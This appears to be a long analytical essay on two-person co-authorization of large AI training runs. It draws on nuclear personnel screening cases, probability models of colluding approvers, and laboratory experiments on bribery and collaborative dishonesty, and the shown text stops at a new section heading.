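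In January 1990, by the official account, Shyam Drizpaul, a technician on the submarine *Michigan*, shot two crewmates dead, killed a pawnshop clerk while trying to get another pistol, and then killed himself. A lawyer for Drizpaul's family disputed this and said Drizpaul was also murdered. The Navy later found that people had known Drizpaul drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. Admiral Charles Larson, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, called it a "significant lapse in security".

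Abrams writes that all four men had been PRP certified and that recent reviews had found no problems. Metcalf and Drizpaul were fire-control technicians, who help carry out an order to launch a submarine's missiles. Screening was especially important on submarines at the time because their missiles had no coded locks, so the captain and several officers acting together could physically launch them without a code from outside.

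These cases drew attention because so many occurred in one place, which means they can't be used to estimate how often certified people become violent. None of the four men tried to misuse a weapon. There is evidence of unreported warning signs only for Jelly and Drizpaul. The Navy reportedly found nothing wrong with how it had screened Metcalf, and some people may give no warning that a screener could use.

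For Jelly and Drizpaul, the failure came after certification, when the people around them had information that the commander needed in order to act but didn't have. The present rules require immediate suspension for any suspected suicidal behavior, pending a mental health assessment. This requirement would have covered Jelly only if someone had reported the behavior.

### Why people do not report

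Unreported warning signs are common outside the nuclear forces too. Moore and colleagues (2008) studied 54 cases in which insiders sabotaged computer systems in important American industries. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, quote the finding that 97 percent of the saboteurs had already worried supervisors or coworkers with their behavior, and that their organizations had ignored it. In 92 percent of cases, the attack followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute.

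The 97 percent figure makes prevention sound easier than it is, because the researchers studied only people who had committed sabotage. They did not count employees who behaved just as worryingly but never harmed anything. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, ten of whom will become saboteurs, and that 97 percent of those ten and 10 percent of everyone else do something that worries a colleague. If colleagues reported all of it, the reports would name about ten saboteurs and 999 harmless people, so a supervisor who ignored any one report would be right about 99 percent of the time.

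This is a good argument for the PRP's suspensions. A commander who can remove someone for a few weeks without accusing them of anything can act on weaker evidence than one who must either end their career or do nothing. The Air Force says decertification is not a punishment either, though a technician who has trained for years to work on missiles may see it as one.

People who notice a problem often have reasons to keep quiet. Bunn and Sagan describe the case of Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. Yemen later arrested him for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. Mobley called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. Workers had a duty to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none of those union members reported him.

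Supervisors can be just as reluctant. Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, spent years defending suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, yet every formal evaluation he received was positive. Removing an officer was slow and cumbersome, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for political statements would look discriminatory. Hasan was also about to transfer, so his superiors could solve their own problem by waiting for him to leave, a practice soldiers call "packaged for export".

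Hasan was not in the PRP, but his case shows a weakness in any screening that relies on personnel files. However closely a certifying official reads a file, it contains only what earlier supervisors were willing to write down. When an FBI-led task force found Hasan's emails to a suspected terrorist, the office responsible for the case checked his evaluations, found them favorable and took the matter no further. Nobody there interviewed him or his colleagues.

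Nuclear commanders have a similar conflict of interest, since they make the final judgment under the PRP and must also find a replacement for anyone who fails. Abrams reports that commanders short of people had used mentally unstable personnel for short-term duties, and that strict drug enforcement could deprive a commander of needed staff and damage morale.

### Impairment and willingness to deceive

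Screening for co-authorization of AI training would have to identify people who might help hide a run. The PRP looks for some signs of this. The Department of Defense tells certifying officials to consider lack of candor, deliberately false statements, a pattern of dishonesty, criminal associates and anything that exposes a person to blackmail. Officials also consider debt, because it can tempt people into crime, and unexplained wealth, because it may come from crime. The list also includes unauthorized changes to information on a computer system, which resemble what an engineer would do to disguise a training run.

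In practice, the program gives more weight to impairment than to dishonesty. Of the six conditions that require removal, three concern drugs and one concerns alcohol. The others are a revoked clearance and the certifying official's loss of confidence. A proven lie is not on the list, though a commander could treat it as a reason for losing confidence. Between 1975 and 1990, drugs and alcohol accounted for two-fifths of all decertifications, and the military had no separate category for dishonesty.

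Even the questions about honesty are mostly about a person's record. They may identify someone who cheats on taxes or lies on a security form, but are less likely to identify an engineer who is sober, solvent and truthful in private life but would help conceal a training run because the company's leaders say it is necessary. Such a person may never have faced that kind of request. Missile officers certified under the PRP have cheated together on proficiency tests, so certification does not rule out joint dishonesty.

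PRP screening covers debts, but when screening a compliance officer, it would be more useful to know whether the officer owns shares in the developer, used to work for the people they now check, or hopes to work for them later.

The choice of certifying official would matter even more. If a company's leaders had the powers that the PRP gives a commander, they could choose the officer who is supposed to stop a covert training run. They could also remove an officer who refused to allow the run by declaring that they had lost confidence in that officer.

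## What probability models say about a second signature

Even good screening will pass some people who would help hide a training run. Suppose the chance that a given person would do so, *q*, is 1 in 20. If an engineer and a compliance officer must both approve every large training run, and their willingness to hide one is independent, the chance that both are willing is *q*², or 1 in 400, a twentieth of the risk from one person. Better screening also reduces risk by a larger proportion when two people must approve, because halving *q* halves the risk from one person but cuts the risk from a pair to a quarter.

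The inputs here and in the calculations that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured how many compliance officers would help conceal a run. The models are still useful because they show which assumptions the case for a second signature depends on.

### When the two people are alike

Colleagues who answer to the same boss are rarely independent. A correlation, *r*, measures how closely their willingness is linked. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always both willing or both unwilling. The chance that both are willing is then

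*q*² + *r* · *q*(1 − *q*)

With *r* = 0.3 this comes to 0.01675, or about 1 in 60, nearly seven times the risk for an independent pair. But a covert training run begins with somebody who is already willing, so the more useful number is the chance that this person's partner is willing too. That chance is *q* + *r*(1 − *q*) = 0.335, or about one in three, compared with one in twenty if the two were independent.

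This correlation could arise if a single cause, such as a persuasive chief executive, determines both people's decisions in 30 percent of pairs, and each person decides separately in the rest. If the same cause would also sway a third person, adding that person's signature hardly helps. The chance that all three are willing is 0.0151, only a tenth lower than for two. For three independent people, it would be 0.000125.

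Nuclear engineers have long used the same formula for errors. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, describe a 1983 method for estimating how often reactor operators make mistakes. It has five levels of dependence between one action and the next. Applied to two people with *q* = 0.05, the levels give these results:

| Level of dependence | *r* | Chance the second fails if the first has | Chance both fail |
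|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.0049 |
| Moderate | 0.143 | 0.186 | 0.0093 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.026 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The handbook gives these values of *r* without documented evidence and recommends revising them. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park tried to estimate *r* from students operating a simulated reactor, and got values from 20 to 100 percent for eight pairs of steps. I would not rely on any of these values.

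Each estimate of *r* is based on 12 to 16 trials with only one or two joint failures, and uses a baseline error rate of 0.001 taken from another method. In one pair of steps, a third of the students failed the second step overall. Using that rate as the baseline lowers the estimate from 53 percent to about 30 percent. The value of *r* is even more uncertain for dishonesty than for slips in a simulator.

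Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, separates correlated failures into those that one component induces in another and those with a common outside cause. An engineer who talks an officer into helping causes the first kind, and a chief executive who pressures them both causes the second. Keeping the engineer and the officer apart would make persuasion harder, but the chief executive could still pressure both.

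Honest people can also share a mistake. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly 2012) traces linked errors in reactor control rooms mainly to a misunderstanding of the situation that persists from one decision to the next. Even different crews can share a misunderstanding because of their organization's culture. New information can break the link if it is good enough to change someone's mind. A compliance officer who reads only the engineers' summary of a training job is therefore a weak check, even if the officer has never met them. Direct access to the code and the computers' records would lower *r* more than a separate office would.

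### What happens when the initiator has to ask

An initiator can't see who is willing and has to ask, which is dangerous. Suppose an officer who is approached agrees with probability *a*, reports the approach with probability *b*, and otherwise refuses but keeps quiet. After a quiet refusal, the initiator can try another officer. The chance *S* of finding an accomplice before anyone reports the attempt satisfies

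*S* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*S*, so *S* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.5, the initiator succeeds 9 percent of the time. If *b* is also 0.05, the initiator succeeds half the time, although each officer is just as unlikely to agree as before. The difference grows with the number of officers available:

| Officers the initiator can approach | Success if *b* = 0.5 | Success if *b* = 0.05 | Success if *b* = 0 |
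|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 0.09 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the initiator can make unlimited attempts, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of *a*, the chance that an officer agrees, to *b*, the chance that an officer reports. If both start at 0.05, either halving *a* or doubling *b* lowers the initiator's chance of success from one half to one third. Reporting therefore matters as much as refusal, and an officer who refuses but doesn't report only delays the initiator.

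Reports that stay inside the company don't count toward *b*. Suppose half of the officers report an approach to company managers, who pass on one report in ten to the outside authorities. The effective value of *b* is then 0.05, and the initiator's chance is back to one half.

The same ratio determines whether a developer that fears exposure would try. If *G* is the developer's gain from a successful covert run and *L* is its loss from exposure, an approach is worthwhile only when *aG* is greater than *bL*. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.5, the gain has to be more than ten times the loss. If *b* falls to 0.05, the gain only has to exceed the loss. This is probably the best argument for co-authorization, since a high reporting rate can deter a developer that inspection would never have caught.

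Correlation also weakens this protection. If the officer resembles the initiator closely enough that *a* is 0.335, the initiator succeeds 40 percent of the time even when half the officers would report.

The model overstates the initiator's chances because it leaves out the risk that someone who quietly refuses will talk later. With *a* and *b* both at 0.05, an initiator with no limit on attempts would leave an average of nine quiet refusers. Few companies would have that many compliance officers, so the rows for one and five officers are more realistic.

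Nobody knows *b* for compliance officers either. An invitation to break the rules is at least harder to overlook than a colleague's odd behavior. Bunn and Sagan urge managers to ask how they could test whether staff report problems. An outside body could test compliance officers by staging such invitations and counting the reports it receives.

### When the initiator chooses the officer

The recruitment model assumes that the initiator does not know which officers would agree. But a longtime colleague may know who is in debt, resents the rule or would do anything for the company. Suppose 5 percent of officers are certain to agree, the rest would report at once, and the initiator can tell them apart. The initiator then succeeds if any available officer is willing, which happens 40 percent of the time with ten officers. This matches the column for *b* = 0 because the initiator never asks anyone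 who would report. If an outside body assigned one of the ten at random, the chance of success would be 5 percent.

A company's leaders could do better still by hiring a willing officer. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared organizations in which each person picks their own successor with ones in which the superior picks both successors. When the superior picks both, pairs of competent people become more common, but so do pairs of incompetent people. Sah and Stiglitz modeled ability, but the same could happen with honesty. An honest chief executive, who hardly needs a check, would tend to appoint an honest officer, while a dishonest one would appoint an accomplice.

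### Sagan's argument against adding guards

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, officials hurried to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure through common-mode failure, shirking and overcompensation.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's jet engine example of common-mode failure. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40 percent of engine failures take out every engine. If each engine has an illustrative 1 percent chance of failing, a plane with one engine crashes 1 percent of the time and a plane with two crashes 0.8 percent of the time, but a plane with three crashes 1.2 percent of the time, more often than with one. Similarly,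 every new guard is another potential insider. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites, where guards were responsible for 41 percent of the thefts.

People, unlike engines, know about their backups and may shirk by leaving the work to them. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this explains the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches were apparently upside down although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman concludes that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the mistake. One crash can't establish that, since all the reviewers may have worked from the same faulty drawing.

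Overcompensation means taking bigger risks because a safeguard exists. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Managers at the shuttle's booster manufacturer stopped supporting a launch delay after a NASA official reminded them that each booster joint had a second O-ring, a rubber seal, behind the first. The cold had made both rings less resilient. Other explanations of the decision emphasize pressure to launch or NASA's habit of accepting a risk until someone proved it too high, so the case only partly supports Sagan. An engineer could still make a similar mistake by submitting a doubtful training run, assuming the compliance officer will catch any problem.

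### How much the number of guards matters

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied in the same issue of the journal. He accepted that guards affect one another and added other reasons for caution, such as overtime and rushed background checks. But he objected that there was no public data on how strong these effects were. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero with six guards.

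Bunn showed how much depends on that subtraction. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job, using Sagan's assumption and three alternatives from Bunn:

| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | By 0.95 | Effectiveness starts at 10% and grows by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
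| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

Bunn considered multiplication more plausible than subtraction, since many sites employ large guard forces and evidently do not find them useless. The last column represents guards who would run from an attack if badly outnumbered but fight if enough others were with them. In all four columns, two guards do better than one. So even on Sagan's own numbers, shirking is a reason to doubt the value of adding a third or sixth person, but not a second.

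In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) models why people who check for errors shirk. Each checker weighs the effort of checking against a penalty that falls in full on every checker if an error gets through. Adding a checker makes it less likely that any one person's effort will matter, so everyone checks less carefully. Whether the team becomes more reliable depends on how much effort each person saves by slacking. If halving the chance of missing an error always takes the same effort, the loss of care exactly offsets the benefit of extra checkers.

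An outside body could counter this by planting bad requests and penalizing each officer who approves one, whatever the other officer does. Each officer would then always have a personal reason to make the effort. Bunn similarly suggests using the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage to measure how guards' performance changes with the size of the force.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. A site needed ten guards but had eight, and its managers hired more whenever they noticed a shortfall in security. Without side effects, the hiring closed the gap. Ghaffarzadegan then assumed that managers could properly supervise only ten guards, and that infiltrators would rise from 0.05 to 1 percent of the force if it grew to 12. Security improved at first and then fell, which led the managers to hire even more guards.

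In the simulation, shirking alone wasted money and made infiltration worse, but it did not reduce security. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security either, but it led managers to take on more risky facilities until infiltrators could do serious harm. When supervision expanded along with the guard force, security stayed close to the desired level.

These results depend largely on the models' assumptions. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55 percent, whereas Sagan let it fall to zero, so shirking alone can make adding guards backfire in Sagan's model but not in Ghaffarzadegan's. The finding about supervision is more useful because it concerns something a manager can change. In 2014, Bunn and Sagan wrote that managers should not assume more guards automatically mean more security, a milder claim than the title of Sagan's article might suggest.

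### Access for more people or approval by two

Much of Sagan's case concerns adding people who can each do harm alone. If *n* people each have full access and an independent probability *q* of being corruptible, the chance that at least one is corruptible is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For two people with *q* = 0.05, this is 0.0975, nearly double the risk from one person. If the two must act together to do harm, the relevant chance is that both are corruptible, which is 0.0025, or 39 times lower. Bunn notes that a larger guard force can make a two-person rule possible, because a very small one may not have enough people to work in pairs.

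An AI developer could confuse these arrangements by hiring more compliance officers. Suppose it has five, each with an independent 0.05 chance of being corruptible, and any one of them can approve a run. The chance that at least one is corruptible is 0.226, so an engineer who wants an accomplice is better off than with a single officer. If any two of the five must sign, the chance that at least two are corruptible is 0.023. If two particular officers must sign, the chance that both are corruptible is 0.0025. A large pool makes it easier to cover vacations, but it also lets the person initiating the run choose who signs.

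Requiring two approvals also blocks more legitimate work. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, if each reviewer approves a project with probability *p*, a rule requiring both approvals passes it with probability *p*², while a rule requiring only one of the two passes it with probability *p*(2 − *p*). Suppose an honest reviewer approves 95 percent of lawful training runs and, by mistake, 10 percent of forbidden ones. Requiring two approvals lets through only 1 percent of the forbidden runs but rejects almost 10 percent of the lawful ones. If 99 percent of requests are lawful, the second approval is worth having only when a forbidden run does more than about 52 times as much harm as a lawful run does good. That may well be true for the most dangerous systems, but a second approval would be hard to justify for every routine job.

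Allowing an appeal can reduce the number of lawful runs that are rejected. If a developer may take a rejected request to a second, independent pair of reviewers, the two pairs together approve 99 percent of lawful runs and 2 percent of forbidden ones. Both rates are better than a single reviewer's. The number of appeals has to be limited, though, because with five pairs to try, a forbidden run is approved almost 5 percent of the time.

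### When a group is worse than one person

In the correlation formula, a pair is never riskier than one of its members alone, because the chance that both are willing is at most *q*. Dumas (2001) argues in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High* that groups in the nuclear forces can be less reliable than individuals. That requires group membership to change what people are willing to do. Suppose a domineering leader raises *q* from 0.05 to 0.3 and *r* to 0.7. The chance that both members of a pair are willing is then 0.237, almost five times the 0.05 risk from one person outside the leader's influence.

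Dumas describes several ways this might happen. Subordinates edit bad news out of their reports, so the people at the top make decisions based on false information. Frank Rowsome, a safety expert at the Energy Department, wrote that two of the six review leaders he had worked under cut reviews short to please management with good news. He added that "those of us who help to cover up deficiencies are rewarded". Dumas also describes groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for when members of a close group value agreement so much that they stop questioning their plans.

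In the most extreme case, a deluded but charismatic leader draws otherwise sane people into the delusion. Dumas cites cults such as Jim Jones's at Jonestown, and he worries that the same could happen on missile submarines, whose officers control almost every part of the crew's life during months of isolation. He gives no case of this happening on a submarine and considers it unlikely. Cult members also chose to follow their leader, unlike most sailors. Groupthink and edited reports are more plausible dangers in an AI company, and experiments on shared dishonesty offer some evidence on whether partners corrupt each other.

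Dumas suggests assigning a member of the group to criticize its plans, listening to outsiders who disagree, and rotating crews and commanders. Rotation would keep a compliance officer from becoming too loyal to the engineers. It would also give a patient initiator a new officer to approach after each rotation, so it is a good idea only where officers are likely to report being approached.

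## Experiments on joint approval and shared dishonesty

Economists and psychologists have paid people to play games in which cheating is profitable, to test whether partners restrain or corrupt each other. Several of these games test the "four-eyes principle", a rule that two people must agree before a decision takes effect. Anti-corruption bodies had long recommended the rule, but Schikora (2011) looked for earlier evidence that it reduced bribery and found none. In the experiment reported in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, the rule increased bribery.

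### One official or two

The 192 participants at the University of Munich played for units worth five cents each. A briber could offer an official up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. An official who rejected the offer kept only the original amount, and the rest went to the public. An official who accepted kept the tripled amount and could then spend 4 units to do the briber a favor worth 16. The favor cost the public 24 units, which came out of other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

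An official could also keep the bribe and do nothing, which paid the most in any single round. Bribery therefore worked only if the briber and the official came to trust each other, and they had ten rounds together to build that trust.

In half the sessions, two officials had to decide jointly. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if that failed they could exchange typed messages for a minute. A pair that still disagreed had to turn the briber down, so either official could block a deal.

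With one official, 25 percent of possible deals ended in a favor for the briber. With two officials, the share was 47 percent when each received the full bribe and 42 percent when they split it. The increase is statistically significant, although it is based on only 28 pairs of officials.

Most of the increase came after the officials had made their first choices. When each received the full bribe, both initially favored the briber in 24 percent of deals, about the same rate as for a single official. They disagreed in another 32 percent, and the briber got the favor in 73 percent of those cases, even though the reluctant official could have blocked it by holding out.

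The veto didn't help much even on the first choices, for two reasons. Each official in a pair initially favored the briber about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a lone official. The two officials' choices were also correlated. Independent choices would have produced a joint yes in 16 percent of deals, so the actual 24 percent implies a correlation of about one third, close to the 0.3 in the earlier illustration. Both officials had seen the same offers from the same briber, which may explain some of the correlation.

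The typed messages help explain why the reluctant officials gave in. Of 132 statements, 56 percent argued for ways to get more money from the briber over time, and only 12 percent mentioned the harm to others. When someone mentioned the harm, an argument for cooperating with the briber usually followed in the same conversation, and most of those conversations ended in a favor for the briber.

Schikora concludes that two people are better than one at working out a profitable long-term strategy. Pairs rejected small bribes to teach the briber to offer more, and rewarded large ones. In Schikora's statistical model, a bribe of 2 units succeeded 15 percent of the time with one official and 9 percent with two. A bribe of 7 units succeeded 47 percent of the time with one official and 63 percent with two.

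The briber needed an official's help in every version of this game, so Schikora compared one gatekeeper with two. A developer that needs nobody's approval today would be going from no gatekeeper to one. The experiment therefore gives reason for caution about requiring two compliance officers to reach agreement by discussion, but little evidence on whether the first officer is worth having.

### What changes when the two can talk

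*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals. The participants were students at the universities of Kassel in Germany and Nankai in China. The study's dataset, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), gives their number as 504. Groups of three played the briber and the official, and their members could talk to each other and had to agree. The finding held for both roles and both countries, except that German women behaved more honestly in groups than alone.

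Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch got a more encouraging result by requiring two would-be bribers, who couldn't communicate, to both agree to pay. The rule made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

In a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) tested whether communication could explain the contrast. In a game with 177 people at the University of Passau, a firm could offer two officials a bribe, which took effect only if both accepted. Some pairs could chat for 30 seconds before deciding, and others could not.

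The chat hardly changed how often individual officials accepted bribes, which was 50 percent of the time without it and 52 percent with it. But both officials accepted the same bribe 25 percent of the time without the chat, as expected if they chose independently, and 41 percent of the time with it. By the earlier formula, the half-minute chat raised the correlation between their choices from about zero to nearly 0.6.

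Horten's participants played for snacks, and the harm to society was Horten tearing up a sheet of paper, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. But the mechanism is plausible, and it fits what happened to Schikora's reluctant officials. A compliance officer has to talk to engineers to understand a training run. But if the officer sent a provisional decision to the outside body before any discussion of whether to approve, there would be a record if the officer later dropped an objection.

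In *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019) report an experiment in which the four-eyes rule did reduce corruption. They attribute the reduction to greater uncertainty. When they added go-betweens who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept, the benefit disappeared. This fits the earlier model, in which an initiator did much better by knowing in advance which officers were willing.

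### Shared profit

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied lying without a briber. Twenty pairs of participants in Germany rolled dice in private. The first player reported a number, and the second player saw it, rolled, and reported another. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything.

Honest players would match about one time in six. Over 20 rounds, the pairs reported a match 81.5 percent of the time. Another 36 people, who each played both parts alone, reported a match 55 percent of the time.

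Other pairs played with different pay for the second player, the only one who could turn a miss into a match by lying. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often that player lied after a miss, assuming nobody concealed a genuine match.

| Pay for the second player | Matches reported | Misses falsely reported as matches |
|---|---|---|
| The matching number, in euros | 81.5% | 78% |
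| €6 for any match | 76.5% | 72% |
| €1 for any match | 61% | 53% |
| €1 whether or not the numbers match | 41.5% | 30% |
| One person playing both parts | 55% | 46% |

A compliance officer on a fixed salary is most like the second player who earned €1 regardless of the outcome. Pairs with such a player reported fewer matches than people playing alone, so a second person with nothing to gain may well be better than no second person. But second players on fixed pay still lied after almost a third of their misses, purely to benefit a stranger. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect, which suggests that engineers' bonuses matter as well as the officer's.

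Weisel and Shalvi think two moral rules compete in this game, one to tell the truth and the other to cooperate with a partner. Players also took cues from each other. When profits were shared, five of the players who reported first claimed a six in every round. All five of their partners reported a match every time, compared with only a third of the other partners.

The researchers repeated the main comparison in the United Kingdom and got similar results. Doubling the payoffs made no difference. Adding £2 to every outcome, so that everyone earned something, seemed to reduce lying when profits were shared, but the evidence for that was weaker.

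*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 experimental treatments, with 10,923 participants, in which groups could profit from lying. People lied more when their partners lied and as a task went on, and less when the lie hurt a third party. The results also favored the prediction that groups lie more when they make one joint decision than when their members decide separately, which is another reason to have officers decide separately.

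The larger body of evidence does not support Weisel and Shalvi on shared profit. Leib and colleagues found no clear difference in dishonesty between groups whose members gained equally from a lie and groups whose members did not. But in some of the unequal groups every member still had a reason to lie, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixed pay. It would still be unwise to assume that a fixed salary alone will keep an officer honest.

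Leib and colleagues' averages are hard to interpret because they combine 21 very different tasks, from dice games to restaurant diners who received too much change. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, made this objection to an earlier meta-analysis of individual dishonesty that covered less varied tasks, arguing that even studies of private coin flips differ too much to combine. Leib and colleagues' finding that partners influence each other is more reliable, because it comes from behavior within repeated games.

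### Accomplices who can cheat each other

Real accomplices can gain by betraying each other, which was not possible in the dice game. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 378 students in Rome that added this risk. If the second player reported the same number as the first, each earned that number. If the second player reported exactly one less, that player took both players' earnings. After a partner had reported a six, the second player therefore earned 6 by cooperating and 11 by betraying. Players could also stay out of the game and collect a sure payment of 2.

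The students played 30 rounds in groups of six, and the researchers varied what players knew about each other. When players saw only their current partner's previous report, 9 percent of pairings ended with two sixes, the best joint result. That rose to 12 percent when players also knew who the partner was, and to 39 percent when everyone saw the whole group's latest reports. Betrayal fell from 37 to 39 percent of pairings in the first two versions to 31 percent in the third.

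By chance, the students with the most information were more experienced and had lied more in an earlier task. The main differences remained when the researchers left out the most dishonest groups.

Andrighetto and colleagues also report that second players generally lied less in this game than when they rolled dice alone. That conclusion is doubtful because the researchers measured lying by counting sixes, and a player who betrays a partner on a six reports a five, which is usually a lie too.

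People who had lied more on their own were more likely to betray a partner, but no more likely to enter the game. This is mildly encouraging for co-authorization, since a developer looking for an accomplice may be least able to trust the most dishonest officer. The advantage shrinks if the two have worked together for years and know how each other behaves under pressure.

### Monitors and reporting

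*The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence in favor of a second person. It reports a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries, some versions of which included a monitor who might detect, report and penalize a bribe. Bribery fell substantially with a monitor, because people expected the monitor to expose it. In Schikora's experiment, by contrast, the second official had a veto and a share of the bribe, but nobody to report it to.

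Leniency can encourage reporting. Leib, who led the meta-analysis, suggests forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in wrongdoing. But leniency can also make a corrupt deal more likely to succeed. *Symmetric vs Asymmetric Punishment Regimes for Collusive Bribery*, an experiment in Bonn and Shanghai, compared equal punishment for both sides with milder punishment for the briber. Under equal punishment, bribers were less likely to report to the authorities, but officials were also less likely to grant the favor.

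The researchers had expected something like this. A briber who risks little by going to the authorities can threaten to expose an official who takes the money and does nothing. Similarly, a compliance officer who could approve a covert training run for payment and still report it later without penalty could threaten to report it if the developer didn't pay. An amnesty that expires once training starts would avoid this, but it would also discourage an officer who later regrets the decision from reporting it.

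An officer may also check less carefully without any bribe or threat, because people like lenient checkers. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a task on which they could cheat for money, under a leader who chose how often to verify their reports. Participants saw leaders who checked less as more moral, competent and trustworthy, and entrusted them with more money in a later game. They did so only when the cheating was not at the leader's expense. A covert run would not usually harm the compliance officer directly, so engineers might well reward a lax officer with goodwill. An outside body should therefore be wary of judging officers by how well they get on with the staff they check.

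### From student games to compliance officers

Schikora's participants earned about €14 on average, while a compliance officer who helped conceal a large training run might gain a fortune or go to prison. The effect of higher stakes is uncertain even in the laboratory. Weisel and Shalvi found that doubling the payoffs made no difference, but across the studies that Leib and colleagues combined, larger incentives were associated with more lying. Leib and colleagues excluded tasks in which participants risked detection or punishment, so their results can't show how well the threat of prison would deter an officer.

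Some differences suggest that the games exaggerate the danger. Many of the participants were students, and Leib and colleagues found less lying in older groups than in younger ones, and less in field studies than in the laboratory. Schikora used neutral wording and never told the officials that their job was to stop bribes. A member of a nuclear two-person team has an explicit duty to intervene, and a compliance officer would have one too.

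Other differences suggest the opposite. Participants were mostly strangers who met for an hour or two, with no boss to please or career to protect. If lying spreads between partners over 20 or 30 rounds of a dice game, it could spread further between colleagues over several years.

The games also leave out honest mistakes. Schikora's officials knew what the briber wanted and what it would cost the public, whereas a compliance officer might approve a covert run because the engineers had disguised it. These experiments don't measure how often a conscientious second person would notice the disguise.

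Employees sometimes collude, even though they have much more to lose than students. Andrighetto and colleagues cite the accounting firm KPMG's finding that 62 percent of 750 fraudsters had worked with others. That figure covers only known fraudsters, so it doesn't measure how many people gave up on a fraud because they would have needed a partner.

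## Documented lapses in nuclear units

People who work on nuclear weapons have passed screening, know the rules and can face military punishment for breaking them. Their lapses therefore show better than student games how a second person fails on the job. In the cases that have become public, the second person was asleep, was present but did not check, or joined in breaking the rule.

### Sleeping crews and eight zeros

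In the early 1970s, the two officers in a Minuteman launch center had to watch each other whenever they were near the controls. Blair, who served in one at the time, writes that crews slept on duty all along and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it. While one officer slept, the other was effectively alone with the launch equipment.

Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008), a blog post, reproduces a letter in which Blair wrote that it was "not rare" for the officer on watch to fall asleep too, leaving nobody watching. He also mentioned crew members pulling the circuit breakers on alarms to rest better.

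Blair's most disputed claim concerns the code that prepared a missile to accept a launch command. Each launch center had a panel with eight wheels for entering digits. He quotes a 1973 technical manual in which the wheels stay at 00000000 "under normal conditions". To enable the missiles, an officer turned one switch 45 degrees. The launch checklist had a step for turning that switch but none for entering a code, so the crew could enable the missiles without anything from outside.

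Blair believes the Air Force worried more about delays to a wartime launch than about an unauthorized one. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), he accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of President Kennedy's 1962 directive on launch safeguards. It probably did not violate the letter, since the order Kennedy signed that June covered only weapons supporting NATO.

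When the House Armed Services Committee asked about an all-zero launch code, the Air Force replied that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a blog, the Air Force added that the codes are not stored in the launch centers. Blair called the reply misleading.

The denial could be literally true. According to the old manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to a second panel, which sent the command. The zeros may therefore have been only the setting that released a code already inside the equipment. But that would not refute Blair's main point, because the crew could still enable the missiles without outside help.

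The best evidence for Blair's account is the official 1977 history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force. In the passage he quotes, the command's historians describe a plan to end the launch center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code, so the code must have been there until then. The Air Force's statement about where it keeps the codes seems to describe only the later system.

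### Rivet Save

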